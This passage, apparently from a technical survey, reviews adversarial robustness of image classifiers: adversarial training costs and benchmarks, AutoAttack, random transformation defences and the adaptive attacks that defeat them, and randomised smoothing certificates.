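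Zhang and colleagues measured about 57% robust accuracy for TRADES on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists the model at 53.08%, with 84.92% clean accuracy. On the same leaderboard, its clean accuracy is 2.2 points lower than that of the PGD-trained network from 2017, which has the same architecture, and its robust accuracy is 9.0 points higher. Its boundary error is about 32%, compared with about 43% for the PGD-trained network.

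### Nine times the training cost

With $k$ attack steps, each update needs $k+1$ forward and backward passes instead of one. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured compute in units of one forward pass. A backward pass takes about 2 units in ordinary training, so an ordinary update takes about 3. A backward pass that computes gradients only for the pixels takes 1 unit.

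For TRADES with 10 attack steps, they counted 20 units for the steps and 1 for the model's output on the unaltered image. Computing the loss takes another 2, and the final backward pass takes 4 because it covers both versions of each image. The total is 27 units, nine times the computation of an ordinary update. By the same count, plain PGD training with 10 steps takes 23 units.

Adversarial training adds no computation at prediction time for a network of a given size, but robust networks tend to be large in practice, so their predictions take more computation.

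### AutoAttack

No preprocessing stands between a tester and an adversarially trained model, so the remaining difficulty is to search thoroughly. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 so that the result would not depend on a tester's choice of step size or loss. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
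- **APGD-DLR** runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This divides the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong one by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If someone multiplied all of a network's scores by 100, its answers would stay the same but the gradient of the cross-entropy could vanish. The ratio would not change.
- **FAB** looks for the nearest misclassified image instead of the highest loss. It repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a plane and moves to it while staying close to the original image.
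- **Square Attack** needs no gradients. It alters randomly placed squares in the image and keeps an alteration if the model's outputs show that it helped.

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need informative gradients, and all four compare the model's outputs from one attempt to the next. If the model drew random numbers, a change to the input might seem to help only because of a lucky draw, and an adversarial example that worked once might fail the next time. AutoAttack therefore suits deterministic, differentiable models.

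TRADES itself shows why a gradient-free attack belongs in the set. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, changing only the random seed. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two of these networks.

| | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
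|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 53.6 | 24.4 | 23.9 | 21.3 | 21.7 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Unstable run | 55.9 | 28.7 | 19.2 | 18.9 | 19.2 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

Anyone who compared the two networks by clean accuracy and PGD would choose the unstable one, which is about half as robust. Square Attack fooled it far more often than the attacks that use gradients, a typical symptom of gradient masking. With these settings ($\beta=3$ and 256 images per batch), 7 of 10 runs were unstable, compared with all runs at $\beta=1$ and none at $\beta=6$. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the KL term, which compares the model's outputs with each other instead of with the label, so the model can overfit to the training attack. At times during training, their network classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones. They suggest monitoring how well the attack converges and adding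 random noise to the inputs when it stops.

A fixed set of attacks can still miss adversarial examples. One model on RobustBench uses a discontinuous activation function that keeps only the largest values in each layer. Its robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, but 7.40% when testers restarted Square Attack 30 times. Another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers used adversarial examples made on the network it was built from. The leaderboard therefore shows the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack result. AutoAttack remains the standard test, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (June 2026), which proposes an addition to adversarially trained networks, describes it as the evaluation widely considered most reliable.

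### From 44% to 73.71% on CIFAR-10

Most of the progress after TRADES came from more training images. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) added photographs from outside CIFAR-10, and *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) did the same for its best model. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used 50 million synthetic images. The figures below are the best known values on RobustBench for a budget of 8/255.

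| Model | Year | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 2019 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| *Unlabeled Data* | 2019 | Photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | 2021 | Photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
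| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row is the current top entry. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench*, a comparison of robust and ordinary models, that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the record has stood for about two years.

Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone and puts a different one, MeanSparse, first. MeanSparse adds an operation to the trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. An adaptive attack with BPDA lowered that to 73.10%, slightly below the result for the network without the addition. The MeanSparse version of another leading model also fell, from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the original model's 71.07%. These figures are all upper bounds on robust accuracy, so they don't prove that the addition does harm, but there is little evidence left that it helps.

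### Synthetic data, scale and a ceiling near 90%

Adversarial training needs more data partly because it overfits easily. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), robust accuracy on test images usually peaks soon after the trainer first lowers the learning rate, then drops considerably as training continues. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but a generative model can supply many more.

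Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much this helps in more than 200 training runs. They used networks with 6 to 316 million parameters, 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and seven settings of the image generators that differed in realism. To the results they fitted a formula of the kind that researchers use for language models:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of images, and $E$ the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. $B$ and $E$ depend on the realism of the images. The fitted value of $E$ was 0.56 for images from one of the best generators and 0.48 for images indistinguishable from real ones.

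The realism of the images also affects how a trainer should divide additional compute between network size and data. With ten times the compute, the best choice was a network about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images when the images were least realistic, and about 3.6 and 2.7 times when they were highly realistic. By this measure, the 2023 record holder's network was too large for its data. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and reached 71.59%, nearly a percentage point higher. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the compute for each prediction.

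The formula predicts that with scale alone, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs, whereas the record model took a little over $10^{21}$. A projection across nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, and a better training method would change the curve. However, the 90% ceiling has some independent support.

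Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to classify the 2,629 adversarial examples that fooled their best model, and on average they got about 64% right. If they had also correctly classified the 7,371 images that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the labelled object was no longer clear. In 39% of those, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

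This undermines the assumption from the first section that a small change leaves the correct answer the same. On pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8/255 can change the correct answer. Earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary networks do. The evidence is still thin because all three people belonged to the research team. They also made mistakes on the unaltered images, so the attack does not account for every error.

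More ordinary training data also helps, but slowly. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Most were general-purpose models without adversarial training. The attacker could not see the parameters or gradients, but could change the image by any amount, including by covering it with coloured geometric patterns, placing objects in it or changing its style. The attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training images, and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters. Over the full range of dataset sizes, the fitted success rate falls from about 36% to 23%.

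The models with more data also tended to be larger, so the first of those figures partly reflects size. Data quality mattered as well. The best model, DINOv2-G, learned from a curated collection and had a success rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on roughly 155 times as many images from the web came close but did not beat it. These figures cannot be compared with AutoAttack figures, because in AutoAttack the attacker optimises the change with full access to the model.

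### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new model with earlier robust ones, which hides how much accuracy all of them lose relative to ordinary models. Bunzel collected the clean accuracies of 186 models from RobustBench and subtracted those of ordinary models. One comparison used the best ordinary classifier on record, and another an ordinary network of the same architecture. The gaps in the table are averages in percentage points.

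| Images and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

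The gap to the best ordinary model reflects more than adversarial training, since the best classifiers also use better architectures and sometimes far more data. Comparing models by architecture comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but for about half of the models Bunzel had to use the figure for a related network, and the ordinary baselines come from published results with different training recipes. Many robust models also learned from millions of additional images, and the gap might well be larger if their ordinary counterparts had used the same images.

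The averages include many old models. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ten most robust models average 93.65% clean accuracy, against 99.50% for the best ordinary model. That gap of 5.85 points means about thirteen times as many errors. The smallest gap among these ten is 4.27 points, but that system combines a robust network with an ordinary one, so it is not a single model.

The linear classifier from the first section suggests why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Suppose one pixel value is on average 0.02 above mid-grey in pictures of horses and 0.02 below it in other pictures. This clue is very weak on its own, but hundreds like it add up, and ordinary training uses them all. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move each value by 0.031, which is enough to reverse the clue. Adversarial training therefore pushes this pixel's weight towards zero, and the classifier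 loses the clue on unaltered pictures as well.

### Protection against other kinds of change

The trainer has to choose the permitted region $S$ before any attacker appears, and the objective covers only changes within it. On MNIST, for instance, Mądry and colleagues trained a network at a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply soon after the attack exceeded that budget.

A different way of measuring distance creates a similar gap. In a picture with 3,072 values, changing all of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74. Training with this per-value budget therefore includes changes well beyond an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, but they are spread over the whole picture. An attacker with that $\ell_2$ budget can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times as far as any single value moved in training.

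Training against one kind of change can even make another more effective. At 8/255, the classifier with 3,072 weights of 0.01 or −0.01 loses up to 0.96 from its score, while one with 30 weights of 0.1 or −0.1 and zeros everywhere else loses at most 0.09. An $\ell_1$ budget of 10 instead limits the total size of all changes, and is enough to turn ten values from black to full brightness. Under this budget, the first classifier loses at most 0.1 and the second up to 1.0. Concentrating the weights therefore reduces the effect of many tiny changes about tenfold, but increases the effect of a few large ones by the same factor.

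Measurements on real networks are consistent with this. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. Accuracy under the worst of the three was on average 23.5 points lower than under $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone, and $\ell_1$ attacks consistently did the most damage. The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the chosen budgets and because Talluri lists several models with scores that belong to other leaderboard entries. Talluri also summarises a larger benchmark from 2023, in which Dai and colleagues ran nine attacks at 20 strengths against 16 models. Under the worst attack, accuracy fell below random guessing.

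A trainer can include several kinds of change in the inner maximum, but this takes more computation. Ten steps for each of three distance measures would raise the computation for a PGD update from 23 units to about 63, or 21 times that of ordinary training. Some protection also carries over to changes not included in training. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on pictures, half of which had a coloured geometric mask laid over them. The networks became more robust to masks with other shapes and arrangements, but not to masks in new colours.

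## Random input transformations

Random transformations are meant to stop an attacker from testing an image in advance. The defender draws new random numbers for every prediction, so nobody knows beforehand exactly what the classifier will receive.

### 12,528 ways to place a picture

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of an ImageNet classifier. The first resizes a picture of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330. The second places it at a random position on a 331 by 331 canvas and fills the rest with zeros. The number of possible positions ranges from 33 × 33 = 1,089 for a picture 299 pixels across to 4 for one 330 pixels across, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position in total. The classifier needs no retraining. On 5,000 photographs that all four test networks had classified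 correctly, the random steps lowered accuracy by between 0.7 and 2.7 percentage points.

The strongest attacker would prepare for every pattern, but Xie and colleagues called this "computationally impossible" and tested three weaker attackers. The table shows the accuracy of one defended network under a one-step attack and under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches in many steps for the smallest input change that fools the network.

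| The attacker prepares for | One-step attack, 10/255 | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| The network without the random steps | 52.4% | 96.9% |
| One pattern | 51.8% | 97.4% |
| 21 patterns | 32.8% | 62.9% |

The 21 patterns are less than 0.2% of the total, but images prepared for them often worked on patterns that the attacker had never tried. An attacker therefore does not have to cover every pattern.

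Combined with an adversarially trained network and averaged over 30 patterns per image, the defence came second of 107 entries in the NIPS 2017 adversarial examples challenge. It scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the same kind of network alone. But the contest scored all defences on the same attack images, so no attacker had tailored an image to this defence.

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tried to make attacks harder by combining many random transformations. Their defence has a pool of 25, including added noise, blurring, swirling and reduced colour depth. For each prediction, it draws several of these, chooses random settings for each and applies them in random order. Drawing ten of the 25 in order gives about 12 trillion possible sequences, before counting the settings. According to NVIDIA's developer blog,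 the classifier's top five answers included the right label for 57.1% of attacked images, a 24-fold improvement on earlier defences, and attacks required prohibitive computation.

### Expectation over transformation

Attackers respond to randomness by averaging. Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the single gradient in each PGD step with the mean over $m$ random draws $T_1, \dots, T_m$ of the transformation:

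$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(\theta, T_j(x^t), y\big)\right).$$

An attack with $k$ steps then takes $k \times m$ gradient computations. If a transformation has no useful gradient, the attacker combines EOT with BPDA.

The number of draws an attacker needs depends on how much the gradients vary between draws, not on how many patterns exist. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. A single draw then has the right sign only 58% of the time. Averaging draws reduces the standard deviation by the square root of their number, so the mean of 25 draws has a standard deviation of 1 and the right sign 84% of the time. With 100 draws, the figure is 98%.

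The attacker can also average across steps instead of within them. With one draw per step and 100 steps of 0.5/255, about 58 steps move the pixel value the right way and 42 the wrong way. The net movement is 16 steps, which uses up a budget of 8/255.

### The Barrage under exact gradients

The Barrage withstood attacks for about three years. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt it because its makers could not release their code. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using 40 steps of PGD with EOT and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Without an attack, its accuracy was 88.1%.

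Raff and colleagues had attacked their own defence using BPDA, with small neural networks trained to approximate the transformations. In these networks, an output pixel depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so they cannot approximate a crop, which may move pixels much further across a picture 224 pixels wide. An attack using gradients from such networks left the defence with 52.3% accuracy. Treating every transformation's slope as 1 reduced accuracy to 36.5%. Using exact gradients wherever they exist, and the networks only for the remaining transformations, reduced it to 25.2%.

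Sitawarin and colleagues then tested a version of the defence that used only differentiable transformations, so that a failed attack could not be blamed on a poor approximation. They used an automatic search to find the most robust settings. On Imagenette, this version kept 70.8% accuracy against standard EOT but only 6.3% against their own attack.

Their attack differs from standard EOT in three ways that help it work despite noisy gradients. It averages the network's scores over the draws before computing the loss, whereas EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. It gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, which are shortcuts around groups of layers. It also uses momentum, so each step partly follows the direction of earlier ones. Momentum alone would have reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum would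 have reduced it to 51%.

Even this attack needs more than a thousand steps before accuracy levels off, which makes it hard to combine the defence with adversarial training. When Sitawarin and colleagues trained against a 50-step version, accuracy under the full attack rose only to 8.7%, compared with 37.1% for a deterministic network trained with PGD. The defence did better on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 33.8% under standard EOT and 29.9% under the new attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the new attack to 41.3%, still below the deterministic network's 45.3%.

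*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes another defence based on transformations, also reports that the Barrage's accuracy fell below 10% on two ImageNet-type networks under adaptive attacks. The defence proposed in *DRIFT* kept more than 50% accuracy in its developers' own tests, but the Barrage had also done so in tests by its developers.

### Two hundred gradients instead of 30,000

Attackers don't need EOT to break many random defences. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed this by repeating successful attacks by Athalye and colleagues and from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), but with one random draw per step.

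Athalye and colleagues defeated random resizing and padding with 1,000 steps of 30 draws each, or 30,000 gradients per image. Gao and colleagues achieved the same 100% success rate with 200 steps of one draw each, or 200 gradients. Gao and colleagues' attack also succeeded 99.0% of the time against the random crops of Guo and colleagues, with 1,000 gradients instead of 30,000. Against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, it succeeded 100% of the time with 500 gradients instead of 5,000. Random resizing and padding has 12,528 possible patterns, but moving a picture by a few pixels does not change the gradient enough to stop an attack that takes many small steps.

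EOT becomes worthwhile when the randomness is strong. Gao and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range, using attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label. Using 1,000 gradients per image, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images when it took 100 steps and averaged 10 random draws at each step, and on 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each.

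### Training away the protection

Large random transformations can also stop an ordinary classifier from recognising the images. Defenders usually address this by training the classifier on transformed images until it can recognise them. But if the classifier gave the same answer for every random transformation of an image, the randomness would have no effect on its predictions, and an attacker could ignore it.

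Gao and colleagues measured this with up to six of the Barrage's transformations on Imagenette. Training on transformed images restored clean accuracy to more than 90%, but the success rate of the same attack rose to nearly 100%. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.25, training raised clean accuracy from 14.7% to 77.9% and the success rate for a chosen wrong label from 1.1% to 29.5%. The CIFAR-10 comparison is weaker evidence, because 14.7% accuracy on ten classes is barely better than guessing, and resistance to attack matters little in a network that inaccurate.

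The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* includes a small example that can be worked out exactly. Each input is a single number. Inputs in the positive class cluster around 1 and inputs in the negative class around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier labels each input by its sign, and the attacker can move an input by 1. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 to each input. Retraining moves the decision boundary from 0 to 1 to compensate for the shift.

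| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Random shift, old boundary | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Random shift, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% |

Multiplying the two percentages in each row gives the share of all inputs that the classifier answers correctly under attack, which is robust accuracy as defined in the first section. This share is 50% in every row, so the defence in this example saves no inputs on balance. The random shift appears to make the classifier more robust in the last column, and retraining and voting appear to remove the gain, because that column counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. The shift causes more mistakes before the attack, which leaves the attacker fewer correct answers to overturn. Gao and colleagues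 likewise attribute the apparent robustness of such defences to the errors they introduce.

### Robust accuracy when answers vary

If a randomized classifier mislabels an altered image on a share $e$ of the draws, a tester can compute robust accuracy from $e$ in several ways.

The simplest is to average over draws, which gives $1-e$. If the attacker may submit the image $N$ times and needs only one success, the classifier must be right every time, which has a probability of $(1-e)^N$. If the defender takes a majority vote over 21 draws, the vote goes wrong when at least 11 draws do:

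$$P(\text{vote wrong}) = \sum_{i=11}^{21}\binom{21}{i}e^i(1-e)^{21-i}.$$

With $e = 10\%$, the attacker has a $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, chance of succeeding at least once in 20 submissions. A vote over 21 draws on the same image is wrong only about once in a million times.

| Error rate per draw | Correct on one draw | Correct in all 20 submissions | Correct by vote over 21 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
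| 10% | 90% | 12.2% | 99.9999% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.004% | 82.6% |
| 60% | 40% | practically 0% | 17.4% |

At an error rate of 60%, voting makes a likely mistake nearly certain. These figures assume that the draws are independent and that all wrong answers are the same class. If the wrong answers were spread over several classes, the correct class could still win with 40% of the votes.

Voting multiplies the compute needed for a prediction by the number of draws. An attacker can still resubmit the image, since each vote uses new draws. At an error rate of 40%, an attacker who submits the image to 20 separate votes has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

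The scoring rule also determines which attack a tester should use. Against a vote, the attacker has to push the error rate above one half, and EOT suits this because it raises the average loss. For an attacker who can resubmit, an error rate of 10% may be enough. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged accuracy over ten runs and noted that counting any misreading as a successful attack might be more realistic in some settings, but would call for a different attack. Under AutoAttack, their tuned defence had an average accuracy of 85.5%, but only 77.3% when a single misreading at any point during the attack counted as a success.

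*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that testers should judge a random defence by its expected output and use enough draws to estimate that output accurately before declaring an attack successful. At the time, attackers and defenders typically used either a single draw or 10 to 30. This standard makes sense for a service that averages over many draws, but if a service answers after one draw, it would hide the successes that an attacker can get by trying again.

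### The attacker who tries again

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who keeps resubmitting the same image. They called the resulting weakness the "Nag Factor", after children who ask for something until their parents give in. The attacker needs only the returned label, not gradients or confidence scores.

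Suppose a random defence misclassifies every attacked image on 10% of draws, while a deterministic defence always misclassifies the same 10% of attacked images. Both average 90% accuracy under attack. If the attacker can submit each image 20 times and needs only one misclassification, accuracy stays at 90% for the deterministic defence but falls to 12% for the random one. A defender can make the random defence deterministic by fixing the random seed, so that every prediction uses the same draw. On average, this does not reduce accuracy on the first submission, and the attacker gains nothing by submitting the same image again.

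Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies of it. The random version became less robust than the fixed-seed version as the number of submissions grew, even with 100 copies per vote.

They also asked whether fixing the seed makes PGD more effective, since the attacker no longer faces unknown noise. With five or more copies per vote, the fixed-seed and random-seed versions were about equally robust, so the protection seems to come from combining predictions around the image rather than from unpredictable noise. In a defence that purifies images with a diffusion model, however, reusing one noise pattern lowered accuracy from 88% to 67%. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and three were enough to match the original, so a small amount of variation did hinder the attack on that defence.

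Fixing the seed invalidates the usual proof for randomised smoothing, which relies on fresh noise, and does not stop an attacker from submitting a different adversarial image each time. Lucas and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a random defence also evaluate a deterministic version, which is easier to attack properly and shows how much the randomness contributes.

### One attempt, or outputs only

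Randomness is most useful against an attacker who gets a single attempt. Suppose a defender has two classifiers and no altered image fools both. An attacker who knows which one is in use always succeeds. If the defender tosses a coin for each prediction, the attacker succeeds half the time, so the random choice is better than either classifier alone. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* describes a more general result by Pinot and colleagues, who used game theory to show that a randomised classifier can be more robust than any deterministic one. But if the attacker in the example gets 20 attempts, the chance that they all fail is only about one in a million.

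Randomness can also hinder an attacker who has only the model's confidence scores to judge each change to the image. Suppose a change moves the score by 0.001 while the random step moves it by about 0.01. To reduce the noise in the comparison to half the size of the effect, the attacker would have to average 800 queries for each version of the image. One comparison would then take 1,600 queries, more than recent black-box attacks typically need in total. Gao and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of random transformations, agree that these transformations make attacks harder when queries are scarce.

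Noise that leaves ordinary accuracy intact may be too weak to have this effect. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested several random defences on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with Square Attack, averaging up to 10 queries per step and using up to 10,000 queries per image. The attack succeeded on almost 80% of images when the defence added random noise to the input. It succeeded less often against the paper's own defence, which randomly rescales the network's scores after the prediction. Changing the scores has another advantage, according to *Dashed Line Defense* (2026). It can leave the chosen label as it was, while a random change to the input can alter the answer for an ordinary user.

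Neither kind of noise prevents an attacker from training a substitute model on the service's answers and attacking that instead. *Beware the Black-Box* tested this and other attacks on nine defences, including the Barrage. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% compared with no defence. An attacker who works out which transformations the service uses can also average over them on a private copy, without sending more queries. Gao and colleagues note that the defender could prevent this by changing the set of transformations over time.

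## Randomised smoothing: many noisy predictions with a proof

The random transformations in the previous section came without a proof, so their reported robustness depended on which attacks researchers had tried. Randomised smoothing also classifies randomly altered copies of the input, but it always alters them with Gaussian noise, which is simple enough that we can calculate how far an attacker could shift the vote among the predictions. Lécuyer and colleagues introduced the first such defence for ImageNet, according to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which replaced the earlier, looser guarantees with the strongest one possible for this kind of noise.

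### The vote and its safe radius

Smoothing starts from any classifier $f$, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when random noise $\xi$ changes the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\xi) = c\big), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Randomised smoothing adds a separate random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ looks like heavy static and is far larger than the changes an attacker would make.

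Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the winning class, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28.

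Researchers usually set $p_B = 1 - p_A$, as if all the other votes went to one rival class. The formula then shortens to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this shortcut gives no radius when the winning class has less than half the votes. If "horse" has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, the full formula still certifies a radius of 0.29 with the same $\sigma$.

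### Why the worst classifier is a half-space

Suppose the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a picture "horse", and an attacker shifts the picture by $\delta$. Every noisy copy then shifts by $\delta$ too. To find out how far the 90% could fall, Cohen and colleagues looked for the base classifier that would be easiest to attack among those that label 90% of the original noisy copies "horse".

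That classifier may give wrong answers on only 10% of the original cloud. It does the most damage if those answers lie where the ratio of the shifted cloud's density to the original's is highest. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio increases in the direction of $\delta$ and stays constant at right angles to it. The wrong answers therefore fill a half-space, the region beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. For 10% of the original cloud to lie in that region, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the original picture.

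As the attacker moves the picture towards the boundary, the share of "horse" votes falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The top class's share of the noisy predictions can fall from 90% to 75% after a shift of 0.3, to 61% after 0.5 and to 50% after 0.64, where another class can win. No base classifier that starts with a 90% share can do worse, so the radius of 0.64 holds for all of them, including neural networks that nobody knows how to analyse.

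Proving a larger radius requires knowing more about the base classifier, because the half-space classifier changes its answer just beyond this one. Most networks are not half-space classifiers, so their true safe radius may be larger.

### From counted votes to a certificate

Nobody can calculate the exact vote shares of a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
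2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on the candidate's true share that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because the candidate may have won the small vote partly by luck. For a lower bound of 0.9, the candidate needs about 90,300 of the 100,000 votes in step 2. With only 100 copies, it would need 99.

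The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound is slightly below 1, and the radius is 3.8 times $\sigma$. With 10,000 copies, the limit is 3.2 times $\sigma$, so at $\sigma = 0.25$ no image can get a radius above 0.8, however good the network is. A larger $\sigma$ raises the limit but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's accuracy without an attack was 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 44% at $\sigma = 1$.

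Certifying an ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on one GPU. A prediction without a certificate can use a vote over 100 noisy copies, which took 0.15 seconds. The classifier abstains if the winning class's lead could easily be due to chance. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

The theorem applies to every base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier recognises noisy pictures. A network trained on clean photographs often predicts different classes for different noisy copies of the same picture. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues show in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) that the certified accuracy of such networks drops sharply on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To avoid this problem, Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on pictures with the same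 level of noise that smoothing adds. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) added adversarial training, with attacks aimed at the smoothed classifier. Both methods require the defender to train the classifier specially.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids this by placing a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier. The proof still holds, because the denoiser and classifier together count as $f$. The method also works with an online service whose internals the defender cannot see. But it certified 33% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues.

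Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, got much better results by using a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images, and they learn to do so by removing Gaussian noise from training pictures. At step $t$ of the noise schedule, the training picture is $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x$ plus noise with variance $1-\alpha_t$. For each noisy copy, the defence does the following:

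1. Find the step at which the training pictures had the same ratio of noise to image, $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$.
2. Multiply the noisy copy by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ to match the brightness scale used in training.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean picture.
4. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier and record one vote.

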